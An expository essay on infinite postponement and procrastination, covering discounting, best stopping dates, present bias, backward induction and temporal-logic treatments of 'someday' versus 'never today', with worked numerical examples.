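Even the risk of losing everything doesn't necessarily make an agent stop. The same work includes a coin-tossing game in which tails wipes out the winnings. Suppose that heads triples them and the player can quit before any toss. The ½ chance of surviving each toss acts like a discount factor, but tripling more than offsets it, so one more toss multiplies the expected winnings by ½ × 3 = 1.5. A player who doesn't otherwise discount therefore always prefers to toss again. Ten heads in a row would turn a stake of 1 into 59,049, but the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, and a player who never quits is practically certain to lose everything eventually.

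For everyday delays, growth this fast is rare. Crawford points out that under exponential discounting, even a 1% preference for gratification today over tomorrow gives a yearly discount factor of about 0.026. A payoff would have to grow about 39-fold in a year before such a person would wait that long. B's bottle would be worth more than a quadrillion times its original value after a year. The threshold is much easier to pass when discount rates are low, as they are for people who plan for future generations and for investors who don't discount at all.

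### When a best date must exist

Let w_t = δᵗ·v_t be the value, seen from day 0, of doing X on day t. If discounting eventually outweighs any growth in payoffs, so that w_t tends to 0, and X has a positive payoff on at least one day, then there is at least one best date. A consistent agent will do X on one of the best dates.

To prove this, choose any day k on which the payoff is positive, so that w_k is positive too. Because w_t tends to 0, there is some day T, no earlier than k, after which every w_t is smaller than w_k. There are finitely many days from 0 to T, so one of them has the largest value. That value is at least w_k, so it is greater than the value of any day after T and greater than 0, the value of never doing X.

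An exponential discounter keeps the same ranking of the remaining dates as time passes, so a best date is still best when it arrives. Several dates may tie for best, but only finitely many, because none comes after T. She may let the earlier ones pass, but on the last one she strictly prefers acting then to acting later or never, so she does X if she chooses what she ranks highest.

Economists call a more general condition of this kind continuity at infinity. A simpler test often suffices here. If no payoff exceeds some ceiling M and δ is below 1, then w_t can't exceed δᵗ·M, which tends to 0. So w_t is below w_k for all sufficiently late t, which is enough for the proof.

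A ceiling also limits how long the agent can reasonably wait. Suppose X is worth 1 today and could never be worth more than 100, and δ is 0.9. A payoff 44 or more days away is worth at most 100 × 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.97 today, which is less than the 1 from acting now. So the best date must come within 43 days, however the payoffs rise and fall.

Payoffs don't need a ceiling if they grow slowly enough. The button's payoff rises without limit, but its discounted value, t × 0.9ᵗ, tends to 0. The same is true of a button that pays t² or even t¹⁰, though the best date to press it comes later. B's bottle fails the test because its discounted value is 10 × 1.045ᵗ, which grows without limit.

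Limiting how good an outcome can be doesn't remove the problem if the agent doesn't discount. *The Doubling Box* describes a version in which the value of the contents approaches the upper bound of the owner's utility but never reaches it, so the owner still gains by waiting every day. The wine worth 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on also keeps improving without ever reaching a value of 1.

With any discounting, this wine has a best date. With δ = 0.9 it is the third day, as it is for Lattimore and Hutter's rewards. With δ = 0.99 the ninth and tenth days tie, and with δ = 0.999 the best day is the thirty-first, when the wine is worth 31/32. Someone with δ = 1 who always waits gets 0, which by their own ranking is far worse than what a slightly impatient person gets.

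It is sufficient, but not necessary, for w_t to tend to 0 for a best date to exist. A best date is one whose value no other date exceeds. For example, if pressing a button yields 3 on day 4 and 2 on every other day, the best date for an agent who doesn't discount is day 4, although the values don't tend to 0.

### Wine, charity and the postponed splurge

Pollock introduced his EverBetter Wine in the philosophy journal *Noûs* in 1983. In the passage Futility Closet quotes, he contrasts it with an ordinary fine wine, which improves for a while and then goes bad. Even for someone who doesn't discount, there is a best date to drink the ordinary wine. Pollock created his puzzle by removing the decline.

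Money can come closer to improving without end. Plant (2017), in *The Philanthropist's Paradox*, imagines a donor who cares as much about future happiness as present happiness. Invested money grows and can do more good later, so the donor sets up a trust and tells its executors to keep investing until the money will do as much good as possible. If waiting longer would always let the money do more good, the executors never give it away and it does none.

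Plant considers two ways to avoid putting off the spending forever. First, the fund may eventually be large enough to solve all the world's problems, after which further growth is useless. This ceiling on the payoff gives a reason to stop waiting because the fund reaches it, whereas the wine never reaches its ceiling. But if the cost of solving the problems grows faster than the fund, the fund will never be large enough. Second, the universe will probably end, so there will be some last time at which spending the money can still help anyone.

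A donor who does discount must compare how fast the money grows each year with how fast the moral weight of the people it will help falls. A commenter on the post adds that each donated dollar does less good as the world gets richer, so the payoff from waiting grows only by the investment return minus this decline. The commenter thinks both rates are, as a first approximation, close to the rate of economic growth, which would make giving now and giving later about equally good. The paradox would then be rare in practice, but the logic still holds for cases where waiting does more good.

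Koopmans's indefinitely postponed splurge is the same problem for a whole society. In *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, Rendall describes economists as using it to defend discounting. They go further than Koopmans did, because in his model a society that doesn't discount can still have a best plan.

The model has a growing population that divides its output between consumption and investment. More capital per head raises output by less and less, and society must also equip each new person. These two facts limit the consumption per head that society can sustain forever, and economists call the highest sustainable level the golden rule. Without discounting, adding up utility over an infinite future often gives an infinite total, so Koopmans instead added up the differences between utility per head and its golden-rule level. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development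 planning*, he found that an optimal path exists when each period's utility per head counts equally, which is a discount rate of zero, but not when the discount rate is negative.

The problem arises when a planner multiplies utility per head by the number of people alive, so that every person counts equally. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains how this changes the incentive to save. A splurge does more good if more people share it, and if the population grows exponentially, the planner can reach any number of people by waiting. Waiting longer always brings more people, so the planner never splurges.

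At the golden rule, a little extra capital per head earns just enough to equip newcomers with the same extra amount. Suppose the population grows by 2% a year, and 100 people each give up 1 unit of consumption to build up this capital. If society consumes the extra capital after 35 years, about 200 people get 1 unit each. If it waits another 35 years, about 400 people do. A planner who ignores population size has no reason to start saving, because each person gains only what each saver gave up, but a planner who counts people does, because the 100 units given up become about 200 and then 400.

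Discounting at 1% a year doesn't solve this. The 200 units then have a present value of about 141 and the 400 about 199, so waiting is still better. At 3% a year they are worth about 71 and 50, so the original sacrifice of 100 isn't worthwhile. More generally, weighting by a population that grows at rate n multiplies utility at time t by e^(nt), and discounting at rate ρ multiplies it by e^(−ρt). A planner who does both gives that utility the weight e^(−(ρ−n)t), as would a planner who ignores population size and discounts at ρ − n. By Koopmans's result, an optimal path exists only if ρ is at least n, so discounting must be able to offset growth, as it does for B's bottle.

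Koopmans thought this would shock welfare economists. It seemed impossible to give equal weight to everyone who would ever live if the population kept growing forever, and he concluded that an open-ended future puts "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". The discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* stresses that negative discount rates cause this trouble only when the horizon is infinite. With a finite horizon, the planner can still choose an optimal path.

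Shiell proposes a solution without discounting. He allows only plans in which consumption never falls. This rules out a splurge, which uses up capital and so forces consumption to drop afterwards. With no splurge to save for, the best plan is for consumption to rise gradually to the golden-rule level. The drawback is that more consumption is no longer always better, because later generations must not take more than the golden rule allows. Shiell thinks of this as a contract in which early generations save and later ones limit what they consume.

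Others doubt that the paradox supports discounting. Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, argues that people who gave the future equal weight could never get trapped in endless saving, whether they followed that principle successfully or only tried to. He thinks the real problem is that we can't foresee the end of the world. Saving forever is indeed one of the worst plans by the principle's own standard if nobody ever enjoys the savings. But this doesn't settle when a generation should stop saving, and without a last date, there is always a better time to stop than the one it picks.

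### Why having no best plan is different from being inconsistent

Two donors in Plant's post show the difference, and neither discounts the future. The first is a totalist, for whom the best history of the universe is the one with the most total happiness. The second is a presentist, who thinks that only people who exist now matter.

Suppose giving the money away in 2017 would produce 100 units of happiness, and the money doubles every 50 years. In 2067 the presentist could still direct it to people who were alive in 2017, but by 2117 they will all have died. In 2017 he therefore values giving in 2067 at 200 and giving in 2117 at 0. By 2067 new people have been born, and he counts them too. He then values giving in 2067 at 200 and giving in 2117 at 400, so he has reversed his ranking of the two dates. The totalist values them at 200 and 400 in both years.

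Both donors may keep the money invested forever. The presentist does so because his ranking changes, as Agent A's does, and in 2017 he would have liked to force his later self to give in 2067. The totalist's ranking never changes. If someone made him give in 2067, he would regret not waiting until 2117, but in 2017 he already preferred to wait until then.

A consistent agent ranks plans the same way at different times, so if she has a best plan, she will still want to follow it later. But her ranking may not contain a best plan. Agent A has a best date every day, but it is always tomorrow, so A's ranking changes from one day to the next. B's ranking doesn't change, but it never has a best date. The person with the button and a δ of 0.9 has both a consistent ranking and a best date.

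B has no best plan, but he can still rank any two dates, and he can rank each of them against never. Undiscounted sums over an infinite future sometimes leave two plans unranked, which Shiell treats as a separate problem in growth theory. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, calls cases like B's "Ever Better Situations". In one of his examples, a genie offers a person any degree of well-being they name. The person can know every option and how they all rank, and there is still no best one. Tucker reports that Roy Sorensen thinks any choice would be irrational, while Pollock and several others think it is reasonable to pick some very high level arbitrarily. Neither view requires the person's ranking to change over time.

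B can even break his plans without being inconsistent. Suppose on Monday he writes "open the bottle" in his diary for Tuesday, and on Tuesday he moves the entry to Wednesday. His diary will look like Agent A's, but on Monday he already thought Wednesday was better than Tuesday, so the plan he dropped was never his first choice. A broken plan is evidence of a changed preference only if the person thought the plan was best when making it.

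The two agents would behave differently if Tuesday were their last chance to act. On Tuesday, Agent A values acting that day at −1 and never acting at 0, so she would refuse to act. Agent B values opening the bottle that day at 11, so he would open it.

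## What does reasoning back from a last day show?

A last chance to do X separates Agent A from Agent B because each must either do X then or never do it. An agent that knows what it will do on the last day can also take that into account the day before. Backward induction works out what the agent will do on the last day, then moves back one day at a time to today.

### Agent A's deadline

Suppose Agent A has ten days in which to do X. As before, she assigns a value of −1 to doing X on the current day, 10 × 0.9ᵏ to doing it in k days, and 0 to never doing it.

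On day 10, she can do X now, which is worth −1, or never, which is worth 0. She doesn't do it.

On day 9, she would like to do X on day 10, which would be worth 9. But she foresees that she won't do it then, so waiting is worth 0. Doing X on day 9 is worth −1, so she waits.

On day 8, she foresees that she won't do X on either of the remaining days, so she again compares −1 with 0. She faces the same comparison on every earlier day. A deadline of a thousand days only adds more steps to the reasoning, so on the first day she can already predict that she will never do X.

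Because she predicts this, she would pay up to 9 to bind herself to doing X the next day. A contract signed on day 1 needs a penalty of more than 1, because on day 2 she would rather pay a smaller penalty than do X. She wouldn't put off signing it, as long as she discounts the price in the ordinary way. If the contract costs 2, signing today is worth 9 − 2 = 7, and signing a similar one tomorrow, to do X the day after, is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3.

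Economists call people sophisticated if they foresee how their preferences will change, and naive if they expect to keep their current preferences. A naive Agent A sees no point in the contract, because on day 1 she is sure that she will do X on day 2. She then does nothing for ten days, exactly like a sophisticated Agent A without a contract. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2023) points out that behaviour doesn't reveal an abandoned plan. We could therefore tell the two agents apart only by asking what they expect to do, or by offering them the contract.

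### The now-or-never test

Even without a deadline, we can ask on any day whether the agent would do X if today were the only remaining chance. Agent A fails this now-or-never test every day. Laibson's reluctant exerciser fails it too, since exercising today is worth −2 to her.

In the milder version of Agent A, doing X today is worth 1 instead of −1. On day 10, the last day, doing X is worth 1 and not doing it is worth 0, so she does it. On day 9, doing X that day is worth 1 and waiting until day 10 is worth 9, so she waits. She also waits on every earlier day, because even on day 1, doing X on day 10 is worth 10 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 3.9, which is more than 1. The description "wants X someday but never today" stops being true of her on day 10, when she wants to do X that day.

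The agent in the milder version therefore puts the goal off because it can be done later, while the agent in the original would put it off even if that meant never doing it.

An exponential discounter can't be like the original agent. If she ever prefers doing X on a given day to never doing it, she still has that preference when the day comes, so she passes the test then. If at least one such day falls before a deadline, she will do X by the deadline.

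Agent B passes the test every day. If he has ten days to open the bottle, which improves by 10% a day, he waits until the tenth day and opens it. He puts it off forever only when there is no last day.

The test has no clear answer for Agent C. On the last possible date, she can only have the party by having it that day. She wants the party to happen but doesn't want it on that day, so she has to decide which of these wants matters more.

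### Four Saturdays

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) uses an example to show that people who foresee their own delays may still put things off for a while. Someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film at the cinema. The films get better each week, so she gives up a film worth 3, 5, 8 or 13 to her, depending on the Saturday. The report's reward comes later and is the same whichever Saturday she picks. She gives half weight to everything after today (β = 1/2) and doesn't otherwise discount.

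A consistent person, with β = 1, writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film.

The naive person compares a cost of 3 today with half of 5 next week, which is 2.5, and decides to write the report next week. On the second Saturday she compares 5 with half of 8, and on the third she compares 8 with half of 13. She waits each time and so misses the best film.

The sophisticated person works backward from the fourth Saturday.

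| Saturday | Cost of writing now | What happens if she waits | Cost of waiting, as she sees it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 13 | She can't wait | | Write |
| Third | 8 | She writes on the fourth | 6.5 | Wait |
| Second | 5 | She writes on the fourth | 6.5 | Write |
| First | 3 | She writes on the second | 2.5 | Wait |

She therefore waits one week and writes the report on the second Saturday. She is willing to skip the first because she knows she will work on the second to avoid missing the best film.

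The report is compulsory. Suppose instead that she may skip it, and that writing it brings a later reward of 20, which counts as 10 on the day she writes it. On the fourth Saturday, writing is worth 10 − 13 = −3, so she would fail the now-or-never test and skip the report. The third Saturday is therefore her last chance, and she would write it then, because doing so is worth 10 − 8 = 2. On the second Saturday she would wait for the third, because writing at once is worth 5 and waiting is worth half of 20 − 8, which is 6. On the first Saturday, writing is worth 7 and waiting for the third is worth 6, so she writes the report immediately.

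The naive person never writes it. On each of the first three Saturdays, writing it the next Saturday looks slightly better than writing it now (7.5 against 7, 6 against 5 and 3.5 against 2), and on the fourth she would rather not write it at all. She would have passed the now-or-never test on any of the first three.

Even a slight bias can do a naive person great harm. Suppose the cost of a compulsory task rises 10% each week and β is 0.9. Next week's cost then counts as 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of this week's, so a naive person puts the task off every week. If the deadline is a year away, the cost is about 142 times the original by the time she does it. A sophisticated person with the same bias will put the task off for one week but not for two, because 0.9 × 1.1² is about 1.09, so the cost never rises by more than 10%. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that, for tasks whose costs come first,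 a small bias can do great harm only to people who don't foresee it.

Akerlof seems naive by this standard, because each morning for eight months he decided to send the box the next day. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) say in *Present Bias* that neither an exponential discounter nor a sophisticated person would predict hundreds of times that she will start a diet tomorrow and be wrong each time. They also credit Akerlof with the first serious study of naivety's effects.

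Other behaviour suggests some foresight. People join Christmas clubs, which lock up their savings until December, and a naive person would see no need for the lock. But naive people may make similar choices for other reasons. Savings that are hard to withdraw often pay a higher return, so a naive saver might choose them too. Someone who keeps buying snacks in small, expensive packets may be trying to limit how much she eats at home, or she may wrongly expect each time that she won't want many.

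### Acting too early

Foresight is less helpful when the pleasure comes first. Suppose the same person has a coupon for one of the four films, which are now worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. A consistent person waits for the best film. A naive person plans to wait too, but goes on the third Saturday, because 8 is more than half of 13. A sophisticated person foresees this, so she would go on the second Saturday, because 5 is more than half of 8. She foresees that too, so she goes on the first Saturday, because 3 is more than half of 5, and sees the worst film.

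She may even do an unpleasant task earlier than a consistent person would. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a paper is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday evening and 18 if she writes it on Saturday or Sunday, but she must miss televised sport worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday or 13 on Sunday. With β = 1/2 again, she would rather write it on Saturday than on Friday. But she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes it on Friday.

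Her fear of delay is correct. *A Vague Theory of Choice over Time* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2004) describes someone who acts too early because of a mistaken fear of delay, which it calls the "now or never fallacy". In its model, people discount exponentially but can't compare discounted values that are close together, so in those cases they choose the larger sum.

Suppose someone can take a payment of 80 today, 92 tomorrow or 100 the day after. Her daily discount factor, δ, is 0.8, and she can't tell apart values that differ by 10 or less. Today the three payments are worth 80, 73.6 and 64.

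- She prefers 80 today to 100 in two days, because 80 exceeds 64 by more than 10.
- She prefers 100 in two days to 92 tomorrow, because their values are too close to compare and 100 is the larger sum.
- She prefers 92 tomorrow to 80 today, for the same reason.

Her preferences are circular. Today she prefers the 100 to the 92, the 92 to the 80, and the 80 to the 100. If she is naive, she assumes that tomorrow she will still prefer to wait for the 100, so she takes the 80 today. But tomorrow the 92 will be worth 92 to her and the 100 only 80, a difference she will notice, so she would take the 92. A sophisticated person foresees this, so she waits a day and takes the 92.

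The naive person wrongly treats the choice as now or never, or at least as now or much too late. The now-or-never test shows what someone would do if there were no later chance, so it isn't a reason to act early when there is one. Manzini and Mariotti offer the naive person's fallacy as a possibility that people may recognize in themselves, but they don't measure how common it is. Neither exponential discounting nor a simple bias toward the present can produce the fallacy, because both rank the options consistently at any one moment.

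### When there is no last day

Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues (2014), in *Non-existence of subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium in perfect information games with infinite horizon*, describe backward induction as working from the leaves of a decision tree back to its root. A tree that goes on forever has no leaves, so backward induction has nowhere to start.

Showing that the original Agent A always waits doesn't require a last day. If she expects to do X later, waiting is worth something positive, and if she expects never to do it, waiting is worth 0. Both are better than the −1 she gets from doing X now, so she waits whatever she expects. The only plan she can correctly expect to follow is therefore never to do X.

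In the milder version, her choice today depends on what she expects to do later. She would do X today if she thought she would never do it later, since 1 is better than 0, but she would wait if she thought she would do it tomorrow. We can replace the induction with a search for a plan that she would follow on every day if she expected to follow it on all later days. Game theorists call this an equilibrium between her present and later selves. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) uses plans of this kind to study tasks with no deadline. It also requires that what a person expects to do on a given date stays the same as the date approaches.

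Doing X in 21 days is worth about 1.09 to the milder Agent A, and doing it in 22 days is worth about 0.98. So she would rather wait 21 days than do X today, but would rather do it today than wait 22 days. The only plans that work have her ready to do X on every 22nd day. She does it on the first of these days because she knows that skipping it would mean waiting another 22 days. That first day could be today or any of the next 21 days, and her preferences don't determine which.

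A deadline determines when she does X. If day 30 is the last day, she would do X then if she hadn't already, and counting back 22 days shows that she does it on day 8. A naive person with the same preferences waits until day 30. Without a deadline, the naive person never does X, even though every day she would rather do it that day than never.

A small mistake about herself can have the same effect. Suppose she believes that doing X in future will be worth 1.1 to her on the day, when it will really be worth 1. She then expects to be ready every 21 days. On such a day, doing X is worth 1 and waiting for the next is worth 1.09, so she waits. If she doesn't learn from this, she waits forever. If she had expected 1.05, she would still have expected to be ready every 22 days, and she would have done X. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in their model, too, severe procrastination in any given situation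 requires a minimum amount of naivety. But for any amount of naivety, however slight, there is some situation in which the person procrastinates severely.

In *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015) use a different method for a smoker who keeps planning to quit. The smoker knows how long he will live, so he has a last day. But time in their model is continuous, so there is no second-to-last moment to reason back to.

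The pain of quitting grows exponentially, by about 65% per unit of time. If the smoker never quits, he suffers it at the end of his life as a painful death. He gives pain that is s units of time away a weight of 1/(1 + s). Quitting one unit from now therefore seems only about 82% as painful as quitting today, and no other time seems better. Until he has less than one unit left, he keeps planning to quit one unit later. After that, he plans not to quit at all, so he smokes until he dies.

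Huang and Nguyen-Huu start with this naive plan and ask what the smoker should do now if his later selves will follow it. Under that plan, if he doesn't quit now, he never will. With 10 units of life left, the discounted cost of never quitting is about 13 times the cost of quitting today, so he should quit at once. With 2 units left, it is about 91% of the cost of quitting today, so he keeps smoking. His best choice changes at about 2.5 units. Huang and Nguyen-Huu then ask the same question about the revised plan and find that it needs no further change.

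The answer depends on the starting plan. In continuous time, "always quit immediately" is also an equilibrium, because a smoker who expects to quit an instant later gains nothing by waiting. For exponential discounters, Huang and Nguyen-Huu prove that the naive plan is already an equilibrium, so thinking about later selves doesn't change the plan.

### Checking one decision at a time

When the number of days is finite, we can quickly check whether a consistent agent's plan is the best one by testing a change to each day's decision separately, with the rest of the plan kept the same. If no such change would leave the agent better off from that day on, no larger set of changes would help either. The mathematician David Blackwell proved a version of this for infinitely many days in 1965.

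Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* gives a proof that assumes what amount to dynamic consistency and continuity at infinity. Suppose a plan passes the check but some other plan is better. By continuity at infinity, what happens after a distant enough date hardly matters, so the agent can get most of the improvement by copying the better plan for a finite number of days. On the last of those days, copying it is a single change to the original plan, which passed the check, so the change doesn't help on that day. By dynamic consistency, it doesn't help from today's point of view either, so she can drop it without losing anything. She can drop the change before it for the same reason, and so on, until only the first day's change remains. That change alone must still be an improvement, which is impossible because the original plan passed the check.

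Agent A is dynamically inconsistent. Her plan never to do X passes the check because a single change never looks worthwhile to her on the day she would make it, even though she would have welcomed it the day before.

Agent B lacks continuity at infinity. He cares enormously whether he opens the bottle after a given date or never opens it, however distant that date is. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015), in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?*, show that without continuity at infinity a bad plan can pass the check. Their example has two players, but the same thing can happen with one. Suppose opening a box is worth 1/2 on day 1, 1/3 on day 2, 1/4 on day 3 and so on, and never opening it is worth 1. The plan "open the box if it is still shut" passes, because waiting one day and then opening the box gives a smaller prize. But never opening it would be better than opening it on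 any day.

B has the opposite problem, because never opening the bottle is his worst outcome. None of his plans passes the check. If he plans to open the bottle whenever it is still shut, waiting one day raises the value on Monday from 10 to 10.45. If he plans never to open it, opening it on Monday raises the value from 0 to 10. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that the check is reliable as long as the value of a plan doesn't jump upward at infinity. B's value drops there, so the check is reliable for him, and he has no best plan.

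It is still a bad guide to what he should do, because making every improvement it finds would leave the bottle shut forever.

When no plan is best, game theorists often settle for one that the agent can improve by only a small amount, ε. Flesch and colleagues think it reasonable to give up a small extra profit if no exact equilibrium exists. Settling for such a plan works for the wine worth 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. If B plans to open it on day 99, or as soon as possible after that, he gets 0.99, and no other plan could give him even 0.01 more. It doesn't work for the bottle that improves by 10% a day, because he could always gain as much more as he likes by waiting long enough.

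## What does temporal logic say about "someday" and "never today"?

Backward induction needs a ranking of outcomes, but Agent C has only a list of wants. She wants a farewell party to happen and, for each day, wants it not to happen on that day. To find where these wants conflict, we need a precise way to write "someday" and "not today". Linear temporal logic provides one. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs, some of which must eventually answer every request but have no deadline.

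### Next, eventually and always

A formula of linear temporal logic is true or false on a given day of a history, which is an endless sequence of days. The logic adds a few operators to the ordinary "not", "and" and "or". If φ is any statement, then:

- "next φ" is true today if φ is true tomorrow.
- F φ, or "eventually φ", is true today if φ is true today or on some later day.
- G φ, or "always φ", is true today if φ is true today and on every later day.

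Logicians usually write "next" as X, but here X still stands for the act. Suppose X is C's party and it happens once, on Thursday.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | false | false | false | true | false |
| F X | true | true | true | true | false |
| G not-X | false | false | false | false | true |

The last two rows are always opposites, because "never X" means the same as "not eventually X".

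The unfolding law for "eventually" is that F X ("eventually X") is true exactly when X is true now or F X is true at the next step. So if X will happen eventually but doesn't happen today, it will still be true tomorrow that X will happen eventually. Unlike a $100 debt being paid off at $10 a day, an obligation to do X eventually is the same after a thousand days of delay as it was at the start.

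The law alone doesn't guarantee that X ever happens. Suppose another statement, Z, follows the same law, so Z is true exactly when X is true or Z is true tomorrow. Z could then be true every day even if X never happens, because Z is true on any day when it is true the next day. F X is stricter, since it also requires X to happen within a finite number of days.

### Possible in every finite part

Now consider an endless list of statements: F X, not X today, not X tomorrow, not X in two days, and so on.

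Any finite part of the list mentions only finitely many days. If the last of them is day n, a history in which X happens on day n + 1 makes every statement in that part true. But no history makes the whole list true, because F X requires X to happen on some day and the other statements rule out every day.

This can't happen in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", where a whole list of statements can be true together if every finite part of it can. Linear temporal logic lacks this property, called compactness, because its days are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no day after all of them.

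Arithmetic has a similar problem, called ω-inconsistency. A theory is ω-inconsistent if its axioms imply that some number has a certain property but also imply that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every ordinary number. The theory may still be consistent in the ordinary sense, since a proof has finitely many steps and may never reach a contradiction. But it can be true only if, besides the ordinary numbers, there are "nonstandard" numbers larger than all of them. Nonstandard numbers also matter for the agents who each leave a button to the next.

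C's list has the same structure if we number the days. A calendar with an extra day after all the ordinary ones would have room for her party, but she could never reach that day by waiting one day at a time.

### Why delay never refutes "someday"

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions of two kinds of property that a history can have. If a history violates a safety property, then by some day the violation is permanent, whatever happens later. A liveness property can still come true whatever has happened so far.

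"Never X" is a safety property, because if X happens even once, the property is permanently violated. "Eventually X" is a liveness property, because X can still happen after any finite delay.

So while Akerlof's parcel sat in India, no number of months could have refuted the claim that he would eventually send it. Delay can still be strong evidence against such a claim. If a person who means to act has an even chance of doing so each morning, the probability of 30 delays in a row is less than one in a billion. But this calculation depends on an assumption about how soon the person will act, and "eventually" sets no time limit.

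Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "C stays in town until the party" means that she doesn't leave before the party (safety) and that the party eventually happens (liveness). C's own wants are incompatible because her wants about single days together amount to the safety property "never", while her want for a party is a liveness property.

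Two liveness properties can also be incompatible. "From some day on, the light is always on" and "from some day on, the light is always off" each remain possible after any finite time, but they can't both be true. So a person can have two goals that each always remain possible, even though achieving both was never possible.

### What exactly does C want?

To describe C's attitudes, we can add an operator W, where W φ means that the agent wants φ to be true. Let Xₙ mean that X happens n days from now. "C doesn't want a party on any day" then has at least three meanings:

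- For every n, not W Xₙ. There is no day on which she wants the party.
- For every n, W(not Xₙ). For each day, she wants the party not to be on that day.
- W(for every n, not Xₙ). She wants there to be no party on any day.

The first is true of someone who wants a party and doesn't care when it is. The second is true of C. The third is the same as W(G not-X), which directly opposes her want for a party, W(F X).

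The second and third differ only in whether "for every n" comes before or after "wants", but the third doesn't obviously follow from the second. Suppose C and ten friends have dinner and one of the friends must pay. For each friend, C may want that friend not to pay. It would be odd to conclude that she wants the bill to go unpaid.

Agent A's wants have a different structure. Every day, A wants not to do X that day and wants to do X the next day, which we can write as G(W not-X and W next X). These two wants are compatible on any single day, whereas C's wants already conflict on Monday.

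### How many wants must C combine?

To derive a contradiction from C's wants, we have to combine them by agglomeration. In its finite form, this principle lets us infer W(φ and ψ) from W φ and W ψ. C wants no party today and no party tomorrow, so she should want no party on either day. Repeating the step shows that she should want no party in the first n days, for any n. She also wants a party, so she should want one after the first n days. That want is coherent, even if n is a million.

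The conflict appears only if she must combine infinitely many wants at once, a principle called countable agglomeration. This principle lets us infer W(G not-X), a want for no party ever, from all her wants about single days. One more ordinary step combines this with W(F X), so that she wants there to be a party and no party.

No use of finite agglomeration would produce the contradiction. To prove this, suppose C wants φ (W φ) exactly when there is some day m such that φ is true in every history with a single party after day m.

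- She wants a party, because every such history has one.
- She wants no party on day n, because this is true in every history whose only party is after day n.
- Finite agglomeration holds. If one want is true of all parties after day 5 and another of all parties after day 9, both are true of all parties after day 9.
- She never wants a contradiction, because there are always later parties and no history makes a contradiction true.

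All of C's wants therefore fit with finite agglomeration. Countable agglomeration fails, because no single day m comes after every day on the calendar.

The case for the infinite step is that C can state all her wants in a single sentence: "Whatever date you name, I want it not to be then." Anyone who understands that sentence can see that it leaves no date for the party. The case against is that even finite agglomeration is doubtful for some ordinary wants. Agglomerating C's wants about the dinner would mean that she wants someone to pay and each of her ten friends not to, although her original wants seemed normal. The argument that anyone who never wants to die today must want to live forever depends on an infinite step of this kind.

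### When C must rank whole histories

C's wants may be only preferences about each day, other things being equal. To choose a date, she needs to compare whole histories: a party today, a party tomorrow and so on, or no party. What follows from her wants then depends on how they relate to her ranking of these histories.

Suppose she wants whatever is true in all of her best histories, and that there is at least one best history. If that history has a party on some day n, she lacks the want that there be no party on day n. If it has no party, she lacks the want for a party. Either way, she can't have all of C's wants. For example, if a party is always worth 10 on the day and she discounts with δ = 0.9, the best history has a party today. She still wants no party on any other day, but she can't want no party today.

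If there is no best history, we can say that an agent wants whatever is true of every history above some point in her ranking. Agent B, who always ranks a later party higher and ranks "never" last, then has every want on C's list. For any day n, she wants no party on day n, because every history she ranks above a party on day n has no party that day. She also wants a party someday, because every history she ranks above "never" has one. B can be an exponential discounter, as in the example of the bottle that improved by 10% a day. So an exponential discounter can have all of C's wants in this sense, but only if her ranking has no best date.

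We could instead say that C wants φ if learning φ would be good news, meaning that it would raise the value she expects. Suppose she thinks there is some chance of a party on each date, and some chance of no party at all. If a party on day n would be bad news, the history with that party is worth less than she now expects. If a party would be bad news on every date, and having no party would be bad news too, then every possible history is worth less than the average she expects. That is impossible when the average is finite, even if the calendar has only ten days. It is possible when the average is infinite, as when each extra day of delay doubles a party's value and halves its probability.

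C might also look for a compromise between her wants. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a logic in which formulas have values between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. If the party happens on day n, "eventually a party" has the value δⁿ, which is higher for earlier parties, and "always no party" has the value 1 − δⁿ, which is higher for later ones. The value of both together is the smaller of the two. With δ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

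| Party on day | "Eventually a party" | "Always no party" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Never | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Day 7 is the best compromise. With δ = 0.99 it would be day 69.

To carry out this plan, C has to remember how many days have passed. Alur and colleagues point out that the memory she needs grows as δ approaches 1. If she restarts the count every morning, a party that day is always worth 0 and a party in seven days is always worth 0.48, so she puts it off forever, like Agent A, even though her weights are exponential.

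### Someday, but within a limit

People who say "someday" often have some limit in mind. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi observe in *From Liveness to Promptness* that designers of computer systems tend to read "eventually" as "within k steps" for some unspecified k. We can write the bounded goal as F≤k X, which means that X happens today or on one of the next k days. F≤k X needs no new operator, because it is short for "X, or next (X, or next (X …))" with k uses of "next".

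Its unfolding law lowers the bound by one each day. F≤k X is true exactly when X is true today or F≤(k−1) X is true tomorrow. With k = 3, an agent that waits one day can delay for at most two more. After three days of waiting, only F≤0 X is left, which means X must be true that day, so the agent faces the now-or-never test.

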